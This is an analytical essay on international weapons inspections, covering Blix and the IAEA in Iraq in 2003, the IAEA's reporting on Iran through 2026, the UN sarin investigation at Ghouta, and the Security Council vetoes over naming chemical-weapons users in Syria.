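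Iraq had made the problem worse by secretly destroying many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present. In early 2003 it was digging up one of the disposal sites, where it had unearthed eight complete bombs and fragments of others. But counting the destroyed bombs would do little to show whether any remained unless Iraq could also show how many it had made, and the same problem applied to its anthrax.

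Both sides claimed more than Blix had reported. Iraq's representative told the Council that the inspectors had proved there were no such weapons. Powell spoke of underground facilities that he "knew existed". Blix estimated that resolving the main remaining questions would "not take years, nor weeks, but months", even if the Iraqi government cooperated energetically. He would rather have had twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many staff.

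The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. Blix had nevertheless been right not to declare Iraq free of chemical weapons. C. J. Chivers reported in The New York Times in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, all made before 1991 and many of them corroded. These were remnants of the old arsenal and did not support the claim of an active programme.

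### Why the findings did not stop the war

Powell argued that the number of inspectors and the time they had did not matter, because resolution 1441 required Iraq to disarm openly and prove that it had done so. According to the United Nations summary of his speech, Iraq "must not be allowed to shift the burden of proof" onto the inspectors. This was a fair reading of the resolution, and Iraq, having made the weapons, was best placed to know what had become of them. But a government that has destroyed weapons in secret may be unable to prove it. The argument was also much weaker against the nuclear finding, because the IAEA had tested the claims itself.

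Iraq's record made its denials nearly worthless. Until 1995 it had denied having a biological weapons programme. Powell counted nearly 30 instances in which Iraq had failed to support its claims with credible evidence, and 17 in which inspectors had found evidence that contradicted them. He also recalled that in 1991 the IAEA had been days from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, shortly before it discovered a large one. That was a serious mistake, but the agency made it under a system in which its inspectors mainly visited sites Iraq had declared, and by 2003 they could go anywhere.

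Some American officials had dismissed the inspections in advance. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that the return of inspectors would provide "no assurance whatsoever" of Iraqi compliance. On March 16, 2003, nine days after ElBaradei's report, he told NBC that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Saddam.

The UK Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation chaired by John Chilcot that reported in 2016, gives the fullest public account of how a government handled the inspectors' findings. It found that British officials treated Iraq's denials that it had weapons of mass destruction as further evidence of a strategy of denial. Neither the committee that assessed intelligence nor the policy-makers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. To anyone reasoning this way, a search that finds nothing mainly shows that Iraq is good at hiding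 things, so further searches that find nothing cannot persuade them that the weapons don't exist.

Prior commitments and the military timetable narrowed the choice further. In July 2002 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had written to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." The Inquiry found that by the end of January 2003 Blair had accepted an American timetable for military action by mid-March. On March 7, the day Blix asked for months more, Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a draft resolution with a deadline of March 17. Iraq would have met the deadline only if the Council decided by then that it was cooperating fully, so a divided Council would have counted against Iraq. The sponsors never put the draft to a vote because they could not get a majority.

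Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, needed confirmation that Iraq had committed further breaches before he could advise that the war was lawful. Prime Minister Tony Blair gave it, but the Iraq Inquiry could not establish the precise basis for his view. The inspectors had reported in detail on Iraq's cooperation, but Blair, who was already preparing for war, decided whether their reports showed further breaches.

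Britain's Chilcot Inquiry concluded that Saddam Hussein posed no imminent threat in March 2003 and that most of the Security Council wanted inspections to continue. It also found that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options and had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

Blair and other supporters of the war still defended the decision, arguing that Iraq had cooperated only because of the troops on its border. Blix himself had suggested that the prompt access might be due to "strong outside pressure". They also argued that more than 200,000 soldiers could not wait in the desert indefinitely, and that if they went home, Saddam could expel the inspectors and start again. The Iraq Survey Group judged that he wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which gave this argument some support.

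Saddam Hussein's wish to acquire dangerous weapons in future is a good argument for keeping up the pressure on Iraq, but a weaker one for invading in March 2003, when the pressure was working and Blix was reporting more cooperation than at any time since he arrived. It is also a much less urgent reason for war than the one the two governments had given the public, which was that Iraq already possessed such weapons.

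### What the IAEA reported about Iran in 2025

Iran did have dangerous nuclear material, which inspectors had measured, but whether it was trying to build bombs was disputed. When Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, which is a short technical step from 60%. Grossi has said the stock was enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

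Grossi had just given the Board of Governors the assessment it had requested. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated May 31, drew on all the agency's safeguards information. According to its central findings, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran in secret until the early 2000s, and some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. But the agency had "no credible indications" of an undeclared structured programme still under way. American intelligence had reached a similar view.

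The agency also said it could not provide assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. This is compatible with having no credible sign of a current weapons programme. Iran had not explained what happened to the old material, and since February 2021 it had denied inspectors the wider access that the Additional Protocol provides, so a secret workshop would have been easier to miss than in Iraq in 2003. Grossi later told the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw that he could say there was no weapons programme "because we have been inspecting", and that doubts would grow if inspectors were absent.

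On June 12, 2025, the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, UN Geneva (2025) reported. The Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. In the resolution, which the IAEA published the same day, the Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It did not find that Iran had diverted any or was building a bomb. The Board put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council and supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

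Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant, and declared one at Isfahan to the agency. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran early that morning, and the visit never took place. On June 22 the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

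### How each side used the findings

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, justified the attack to the Security Council in a letter circulated by Danon (2025) in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. Sa'ar wrote that "reliable intelligence" had confirmed that Iran was speeding up a secret effort to develop nuclear weapons, and two sentences later he cited the Board's finding of non-compliance. He described the finding accurately, but it concerned missing answers and old uranium, and its placement made it look like support for the claim about a current bomb programme. Sa'ar left out the agency's statement that it had no credible indications of such a programme.

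The Board's vote did not cause the attack, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered in November 2024, seven months earlier. But the vote made the attack easier to defend. At the Security Council on June 13, Denmark called it disturbing that the IAEA could not provide assurances about Iran's programme, according to the United Nations' *Meeting in Wake of Israeli Air Strikes on Iran*. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) defended the American strikes by citing Iran's hostility, its record and its refusal to stop enriching uranium, and did not mention the IAEA.

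Before the Board voted, Iran's mission to the IAEA had overstated the findings in the other direction. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) claims that the absence of evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of the programme. That absence did not establish that the programme was peaceful, because the agency could not account for all the material. The document also attributes the uranium traces at two sites to sabotage and objects that much of the case relied on documents supplied by Israel.

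The objection about Israeli documents has some merit, because an accuser that supplies the evidence can choose what inspectors see. But it doesn't explain the uranium particles that the inspectors found themselves. Iran also argued that the Board had closed these questions in 2015. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), the investigation paused while the 2015 nuclear deal was in effect, and new questions arose after the agency reviewed its information in 2018 and 2019.

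After the bombing started, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of an organised Iranian drive to build a bomb. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that this came "too late", The Jerusalem Post reported, and accused the agency of having given Israel a pretext. But Grossi had put the main point in writing two weeks before the attack. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, he also insisted that the agency's evidence could not serve as a pretext for military action, which was a political decision. He was right that the decision was political, but he could not stop a government from quoting only part of his assessment.

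### The loss of access, June 2025 to December 2026

The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the bombing began and had decided by the end of June 2025 to withdraw all its inspectors. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites later that year, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections everywhere. Ten weeks later, on November 20, the Board demanded information about Iran's uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling the agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

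Without inspectors on the ground, the agency turned to commercial satellite images. By early February 2026 the images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access, and Iran refused. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

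In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported Grossi's statement that inspections would go ahead. Tehran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi asked the Council in October for immediate access. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant in June and September, the only place they inspected in either quarter.

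Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. Iran was also worried about leaks, and pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Given how American intelligence used UNSCOM, this worry isn't absurd, though it is also convenient for a government that may have something to hide. The agency has offered to start with gradual, technical steps.

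The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented a visit, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The United States had bombed the sites that the four countries wanted inspected. In December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran had the expertise to rebuild, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

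### Comparing Iraq and Iran

In 2003 the United States and Britain set aside the IAEA's finding because it contradicted their case. Israel cited the IAEA's Board in 2025 because some of the Board's findings supported its case. Both times, inspectors reported that they could not account for something, and governments preparing for war treated the gap as evidence of a weapon. Those governments left out the conclusion most relevant to the alleged nuclear threat, that inspectors had found no sign of an active weapons programme.

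The worry about Iran was better founded than the worry about Iraq. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power plant needed, and inspectors' access there had been shrinking for years, while in Iraq access was improving until the week of the invasion. A government could accept the IAEA's 2025 assessment and still fear that Iran would build a bomb quickly once it decided to. Israel could have made that argument about what Iran might do later without implying that inspectors had confirmed a current weapons effort.

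The invasion of Iraq let the Survey Group search the whole country and settle most of the questions Blix had left open, though the war caused enormous human suffering. The bombing of Iran, by contrast, ended inspections at the sites that mattered most. In June 2025 the IAEA could account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium to within a few kilograms. Eighteen months later it does not know where that uranium is, or the exact location of the Isfahan plant its inspectors had been about to visit before the bombing.

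## Ghouta, 2013: the UN investigation of a sarin attack

In Iraq and Iran, inspectors looked for weapons that governments said existed. In Syria in August 2013, UN inspectors investigated an attack that had just killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400, in Ghouta, a belt of suburbs and farmland around Damascus. Within four weeks they established that the weapon was the nerve agent sarin. They had no mandate to say who had fired it, but they published measurements that others used to accuse the Syrian government.

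### Where the Mechanism came from

The team worked under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which grew out of two disputes in the 1980s. In one, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate in December 1980. His experts could not get into any of the three countries, so they interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan. In 1982 they reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss them. (Some scientists later argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings.)

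The other dispute went better for the investigators because Iran, the victim, wanted them there. Iran said that Iraq was gassing its troops, and in March 1984 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent four specialists to Iran on his own authority. They found evidence of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. A 1986 team went further and named Iraqi forces as the users. In November 1987 the General Assembly gave the Secretary-General standing authority to investigate when any member state reports a chemical or biological attack. The Security Council endorsed this in 1988, and the Assembly approved the detailed procedures in 1990, according to UNODA.

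As PRIF points out, the Secretary-General does not need a decision by the Security Council, so no permanent member can veto an investigation.

The Mechanism's roster lists laboratories, "qualified experts" who would go into the field, and "expert consultants" who would help plan the mission and write it up. Governments must tell the UN about each expert's health and vaccinations, and the experts must accept a confidentiality agreement, according to UNODA's *Information to be provided by Member States when proposing experts*. But in 2013 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took his inspectors from the OPCW and WHO, so Ghouta is weak evidence of how well a roster team would perform.

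### Five months to reach Damascus, five days to reach Ghouta

On March 19, 2013, a poisonous cloud killed about 20 people in Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, close to a Syrian army position. The Syrian government blamed rebels and itself asked for a UN investigation the next day. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon created the mission on March 21 and chose Åke Sellström, a Swedish chemical-weapons expert, to lead it. France and Britain had also asked Ban to look into Khan al-Asal and two other suspected attacks.

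Syria wanted the mission to investigate only Khan al-Asal, but the UN answered that it had to consider every credible allegation. The mission's final report, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), records that an advance team waited in Cyprus from April 7 to May 12 without getting into Syria. Inspectors worked from outside the country instead, and in Turkey they observed the autopsy of a woman from the Syrian town of Saraqeb. Several of her organs showed signs of sarin.

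In mid-August, Syria agreed to terms for a 14-day visit covering three alleged attacks. The inspectors reached Damascus on August 18, 150 days after Ban created the mission. They were in their hotel when the rockets hit Ghouta early on August 21, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Day the World Stood Still*.

Dozens of governments asked Ban to send the team to Ghouta, and he made that its priority. The existing agreement did not cover the new sites, so the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, negotiated with Syria again. Syria consented on August 25, and the UN made separate arrangements with the rebels who held the suburbs. The government and the rebels then observed a five-hour daily ceasefire from August 26 to 29.

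On August 26 a sniper fired on the convoy, but the inspectors still spent two hours in Moadamiyah, west of the city. On August 28 and 29 they spent five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, to the east. They left Syria on August 31, and the UN published their report on September 16.

Sceptics have reasonably asked why President Bashar al-Assad would use nerve agent while UN inspectors were in his capital. His government may have expected to keep them out of Ghouta, since it had kept them out of the country for five months and had then let them in to investigate other incidents.

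### Seven and a half hours of evidence

Because the inspectors had so little time on site, they needed local help. Before each visit, they asked a rebel leader to take charge of their security and local doctors to find badly affected survivors. They asked to see 80 survivors and examined 36. They chose people with severe symptoms because these were the most likely to carry traces of the poison. Their results therefore do not show what share of Ghouta's population was exposed.

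The United Nations (2013) report gives the results sample by sample. Local medical staff drew blood from 34 of the 36 survivors while inspectors watched. One laboratory found evidence of sarin exposure in 29 of the 34 samples (85%) and another in 31 (91%). The laboratories disagreed about only two people. Only one laboratory had finished testing urine, and it found 14 of 15 samples positive. All three hair samples were negative. Five of the 36 survivors still had constricted pupils, a typical effect of nerve agents, five to seven days after the attack.

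The inspectors also took 30 environmental samples, including soil, metal fragments, bedding and wipes from floors. One laboratory found intact sarin in all 17 samples from Zamalka and Ein Tarma. A second laboratory found it in ten of them, and found chemicals from its manufacture or breakdown in the other seven.

In Moadamiyah, by contrast, neither laboratory found intact sarin in any of the 13 samples. At least one laboratory found related chemicals in five of them, but both did so in only one, a soil sample. ZNetwork's *Was the chemical weapon agent Sarin gas used in the Damascus suburb* uses these results to challenge the mission's claim of "clear and convincing evidence" that sarin rockets hit all three places. The objection has some merit, because the evidence connecting the sarin to the rocket that the inspectors found in Moadamiyah is weak. But the blood tests make it hard to doubt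 that people there were exposed to sarin, since one laboratory found 14 of the 15 samples positive and the other all 15.

To guard against tampering, the inspectors kept the samples in their possession or under seal until they handed them to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport, in front of Syrian representatives. To check for contamination, they also submitted unused solvents and wipes, which tested clean. Dan Kaszeta, a chemical-weapons specialist who had been sceptical that the weapon was sarin, praised these controls. In comments on the report, Kaszeta (2013) called the environmental results "fairly conclusive" and wished that the United States and Britain had published as much detail.

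The inspectors found the engine of a 140-millimetre artillery rocket, apparently a Soviet-designed M14, in Moadamiyah. Its warhead was missing. In the eastern suburbs they found a much cruder 330-millimetre rocket with a drum-like warhead that could hold about 56 litres of liquid.

The inspectors could estimate the direction of fire at two of the five impact sites. At Ein Tarma, a rocket engine was stuck in soft earth, pointing back along a compass bearing of 285 degrees, slightly north of west. At Moadamiyah, they drew a line from the crater through a hole in a leafy screen and got a bearing of 35 degrees, roughly north-east. That rocket had probably struck the building next door first, which could have changed its course.

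People had walked over the sites and moved fragments before the inspectors arrived, and some brought suspected munitions to the sites while the team was working. This casts more doubt on the rocket measurements than on the finding of sarin. Someone could have moved a rocket part, but faking the sarin finding would have required getting sarin into soil, a window seal and the blood of about 30 people.

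### Decisions made while the laboratories worked

The American and British governments moved toward military action before the inspectors had results. In August 2012 President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", and after Ghouta he prepared to bomb Syria. On August 29 the British government published an intelligence assessment that Assad's forces were "highly likely" to be responsible, and asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. It promised a second vote after the inspectors reported, but still lost the first by 285 to 272. Many members of parliament had the Iraq war in mind.

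On August 30 the White House said it had "high confidence" that the Syrian government had carried out the attack. It published a map of the areas each side held and said that satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory. Budapest Business Journal's *How intelligent is U.S. Intelligence?* reports that Secretary of State John Kerry told reporters that, because of its mandate, the UN couldn't tell Americans anything they didn't already know. Kerry was right that the mandate did not cover blame. But the inspectors showed their evidence, while the White House asked people to trust evidence they could not see, and Kaszeta's change of mind suggests that showing the evidence made a difference.

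Obama decided on August 31 to ask Congress for approval first, and Congress never held the decisive vote. On September 9 Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. On September 14 Russia and the United States agreed on a plan, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sellström delivered his report on September 15. The disarmament agreement therefore owed more to the American threat and the Russian offer than to the inspectors, but they did make it much harder to deny the use of sarin. Ban called the results "overwhelming and indisputable", according to UN News' *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria* (2013).

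### From two compass bearings to an accusation

Ban left it to the Security Council to decide who was responsible, according to Global Issues' *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013). Human Rights Watch traced the two bearings back from the impact sites and found that they crossed near a Republican Guard base, more than nine kilometres from each site. Assad's brother Maher controlled the Guard. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that Western diplomats drew the same conclusion.

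Before the UN report came out, Human Rights Watch argued that only government forces were known to have either type of rocket. This argument is separate from the one about the bearings and has held up better.

In January 2014 Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the American account. A summary of their analysis, reposted as *Possible Implications of Faulty US Technical Intelligence* (2016), puts the large rocket's range at about two kilometres. The UN measurements help explain this short range, since an engine 12 centimetres wide had to push a blunt, liquid-filled drum 36 centimetres across. Lloyd and Postol concluded that the rockets that hit the eastern suburbs could not have come from the heart of the government's territory on the White House map, or even from its eastern edge.

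The estimate that the large rockets could fly only about two kilometres was almost certainly right. Sellström himself told reporters in December 2013 that two kilometres was a fair guess. If so, the large rockets could not have come from the Republican Guard base. The crossing lines had suggested a single launch site only because people assumed that both kinds of rocket came from the same place.

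A short range places the launch site within about two kilometres of the eastern suburbs, near the front line, but does not show that rebels fired the rockets. Eliot Higgins, a British blogger who later founded the investigative group Bellingcat, used videos of the fighting to argue that government troops were operating in that area at the time. Anyone could test the inference drawn from the UN's bearings because the mission had published its measurements. The United States never released the satellite data that might have settled where the launches took place.

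### Who else could have had sarin?

Seymour Hersh made a different objection in *Whose sarin*, published in the London Review of Books in December 2013. He wrote that Obama had left out intelligence that the Syrian army was not the only party with access to sarin, and he pointed to the jihadist group al-Nusra. Postol added in *The French Intelligence Report of April 26 2017 Contradicts Allegations* (2017) that Obama's intelligence chief had reportedly warned him that the case against Assad was not a "slam dunk".

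Hersh had good reason to complain about selective intelligence, especially after Iraq. His alternative suspect, a rebel group, is much less convincing because of the quantities involved. Outside investigators counted at least eight of the large rockets, which would have carried about 450 litres of liquid if all eight were full. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, never produced nearly that much sarin despite spending heavily on a purpose-built factory. A rebel group would have needed to make or steal hundreds of litres, obtain rockets of a type the army had been seen with, and fire them at rebel-held suburbs.

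The chemistry also points towards the army's stockpile, though hexamine is weaker evidence for this than a popular argument suggests. Kaszeta and others noticed that many of the samples contained hexamine, which Syria later declared as part of its weapons programme. One laboratory found it in all 17 eastern samples, but also in three Moadamiyah samples that had no trace of sarin or its by-products. Hexamine is also used to make some ordinary explosives.

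Stronger evidence of the government's responsibility came later. A UN human-rights commission concluded in February 2014 that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in 2018 that laboratories had matched samples from Ghouta to chemicals that Syria had surrendered. Together with the rockets and the quantities of sarin, a match makes the government's responsibility very likely, although theft could in principle explain the match itself.

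Assad fell in December 2024, and courts may yet examine the attack. In July 2026 Syria's new authorities arrested Ahmad Habib Ali, a former colonel who allegedly managed sarin stocks used in 2013 and 2017, according to Ynet's *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (2026). That December a former Assad aide, Bassam al-Hassan, was in French custody over the Ghouta attack, according to ABC News' *Former Assad aide held in France over chemical attack* (2026).

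### Russia's complaint and the other allegations

President Putin wrote in The New York Times on September 11 that there was "every reason to believe" that rebels had used the gas to provoke foreign intervention. After the report appeared, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called it one-sided and complained that the inspectors had not addressed Khan al-Asal and other incidents. A UN spokesman answered that the team had documented the custody of every sample and would return to investigate the other incidents.

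The mission returned to Syria on September 25. By then governments had reported 16 incidents, and the mission found the information about seven of them good enough to pursue. In its final report, it stated how certain it was about each of the seven.

| Incident in 2013 | Who reported it | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan al-Asal, March 19 | Syria, France, Britain, United States | Interviews and hospital records; no site visit | Credible information corroborates use |
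| Sheikh Maqsood, April 13 | United States | Little beyond second-hand witness statements | Could not corroborate |
| Saraqeb, April 29 | Britain, France | Positive organ samples from one autopsy | Evidence suggests use |
| Ghouta, August 21 | Many states | Blood, urine, soil, rockets and interviews | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Bahhariyeh, August 22 | Syria | Negative blood samples | Could not corroborate |
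| Jobar, August 24 | Syria | Positive blood samples, one of them taken by the mission | Probable use |
| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, August 25 | Syria | Positive blood samples from Syria; the mission's own were negative | Evidence suggests use |

Several of these findings helped Syria's case, since soldiers were among the victims at Khan al-Asal and were the reported victims at Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya. The mission also treated rival governments alike. Russia gave it a report of sarin in samples from Khan al-Asal, and France gave it a report of sarin in samples from Saraqeb. The mission studied both reports but relied on neither, because it could not verify who had handled the samples.

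The Syrian government's blood samples were harder to verify. DNA tests showed that they came from the soldiers the inspectors had met, but could not rule out that someone had added sarin to the tubes. At Jobar, one of the mission's own samples supported the government's. At Ashrafiah Sahnaya none did, perhaps because the inspectors took theirs a month later, and the mission made a weaker finding.

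### The Mechanism in 2025 and 2026

The UN has not used the Mechanism since. After Syria joined the Convention, allegations of chemical attacks there went to the OPCW. UNODA has concentrated on preparing to investigate a biological attack, which no team has done under the current procedures.

The roster of qualified experts grew by around 30% over four years, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2025). By July 2026 it had 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories (UNODA, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism*, 2026).

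However, only around one in six of the qualified experts on the list has taken UNODA's two-week basic course, if all seven courses held since 2022 were about the same size. The seventh, in Johannesburg in July 2026, had 16 participants. Much of the training depends on voluntary contributions from a few governments, including those of Canada and Britain. UNODA planned its pilot simulation exercise for November 30 to December 4, 2026, in the Italian port of Brindisi.

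## Who may name the attacker: vetoes and votes since 2015

The inspectors in Ghouta could report that sarin was used but not who used it, because governments had agreed to that limit. A finding that someone used chemical weapons harms no state, since every government can condemn the attack and blame its enemies. Naming the user gives other states grounds for sanctions, prosecutions or air strikes, so the accused government and its allies have good reason to prevent it.

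### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

By 2015 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed that someone was attacking Syrian villages with chlorine. On August 7 all 15 members of the Security Council, Russia included, voted to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which the United Nations and the OPCW ran together. The JIM was to identify, as far as possible, whoever had carried out, organised or sponsored the attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission considered certain or likely.

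A three-member panel led the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, whose *Seventh report* (2017) describes its method. The panel first listed the possible explanations for an attack, including any that governments had put forward. Investigators then tested each one against the Fact-Finding Mission's files, new interviews, satellite images, weather data and the opinions of forensic institutes. They also watched for circular reporting, in which several sources repeat one original. The panel graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and needed only the lowest grade to name a culprit.

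The panel named a culprit in only four of its first nine cases. A table by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, lists these four and two later cases in which it did so. The panel blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks at Talmenes in 2014 and at Qmenas and Sarmin in 2015, and for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. It blamed Islamic State for mustard-gas attacks at Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016.

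Attribution was simple at Umm Hawsh because of the geography. The mortar shells had a range of one to two kilometres and had come from the east or south-east, where Islamic State was entrenched. The nearest government troops were 8.7 kilometres away. Apart from Islamic State, only the Syrian Democratic Forces were close enough, and they were holding the village that was attacked. The Syrian government had reported the attack, and the finding supported its complaint.

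In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have imposed sanctions over the first findings against the Syrian government.

### Khan Shaykhun

On April 4, 2017, sarin killed more than 90 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase, where it said the attack had started. At the end of June, the Fact-Finding Mission's report (OPCW, 2017) established that a large number of people had been exposed to sarin or something like it. The JIM did not report on who was responsible until October 26, more than six months after the American strike.

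The panel considered eight explanations. The two main ones were that an aircraft had dropped a sarin bomb, or that someone had set off a device on the ground to frame the government. The sarin had come from a crater in a road. Experts who studied photographs and videos of the crater thought that a heavy object falling at high speed had most likely made it, and that the metal fragments inside came from a thin-walled bomb. They believed a device on the ground would have done more damage to the surroundings, though they could not rule one out.

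The JIM also commissioned a laboratory study of the sarin's ingredients. One of them, a chemical known as DF, had most likely come from the Syrian government's original stockpile. The panel added that this did not show who had released the sarin.

The evidence about aircraft was weaker. Two videos filmed between 6:42 and 6:52 that morning had picked up the sound of a plane. Syrian logbooks showed planes in the air then, but attacking other places, and one pilot told investigators that he had come no closer than seven to nine kilometres to Khan Shaykhun. A flight map put a plane about five kilometres away. A weapons expert advised that a bomb released at these distances could still hit the town, depending on the plane's height, speed and course. But the investigators acknowledged they had no specific information confirming whether a Syrian jet from Shayrat had attacked the town. The Syrian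 government weakened its own case by contradicting itself. In April it announced that its air force had bombed the town around noon, but an air force representative later told the JIM that no such attack took place that day.

The panel said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible. Its case depended more on the crater than on the flight records. If a bomb dropped from the air made the crater, the rebels could not have been responsible, because they had no aircraft.

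### Russia's objections and the vetoes

Russia objected mainly that nobody from the JIM had gone to Khan Shaykhun. The panel replied that people had disturbed the crater and then filled it with concrete, that a jihadist group controlled the town, and that a visit could endanger witnesses. These are good reasons to think a late visit would have achieved little, but experts were still judging the most important piece of evidence from pictures.

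Investigators visited Shayrat airbase in October but took no samples. They reasoned that if a single chemical bomb had left the base, which covers about ten square kilometres, they would have had little chance of finding a trace of it. Russia's objection had some merit, because the team was already on the base and a positive result would have been strong evidence, even though a negative one would have meant little.

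Russia also challenged the chain of custody. The Fact-Finding Mission had not itself collected the soil from the crater, and inspectors normally give less weight to samples they did not collect. The JIM answered that it used custody forms for its own material and required independent corroboration for every significant part of a finding. The Syrian government had meanwhile weakened the objection by supplying its own samples, which contained sarin. The Middle East website al-bab (2017) concluded that it was pointless to keep discussing hoaxes or bombed fertiliser stores, and that the main remaining question was who had used the sarin.

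The JIM's own report offers stronger grounds for criticism. Hospital records appeared to show that 57 patients were admitted before the attack. The investigators did not pursue this and could not tell whether it pointed to staging or to poor record-keeping. Poor record-keeping is much more likely in hospitals overwhelmed with poisoned patients, but the investigators should have checked. The panel decided that the irregularities did not undermine its conclusions. Its head, the Guatemalan diplomat Edmond Mulet, defended the findings before the Security Council on November 7, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

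By then Russia had already vetoed renewing the JIM once, on October 24, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report. It argued that the Council should read the report first, which was a reasonable request because the mandate ran until mid-November. On November 16 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have renewed the JIM for a year. Russia's rival draft, which would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun, won only four votes. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the JIM for 30 days while the Secretary-General suggested changes to its methods. A government that only wanted a better investigation would have had little reason to reject the Japanese proposal.

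### Two ways round the Security Council

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In December 2016 it had voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria. The vote was prompted by an earlier veto, in 2014, when Russia and China stopped the Security Council from referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The new body does not publish its own verdicts, so it could not replace the JIM.

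The OPCW's members could authorize it to name the attacker. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, and in April chlorine killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. Britain and ten other countries called a special session of the OPCW's full membership, which 152 countries attended, according to the British foreign secretary (Johnson, 2018, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*). On June 27 they voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to have the OPCW identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria (McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*). The opponents included Russia, China, Iran, India, South Africa and the Philippines.

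The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and passed with 77%. If abstentions had counted, it would have had 62% and failed.

In *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives no OPCW body the power to attribute blame, and that states cannot create new obligations for each other without amending the treaty. It also argued that only the Security Council may coerce states and that attribution is part of that power. Iran agreed that the treaty gives the OPCW's staff no role in attributing blame.

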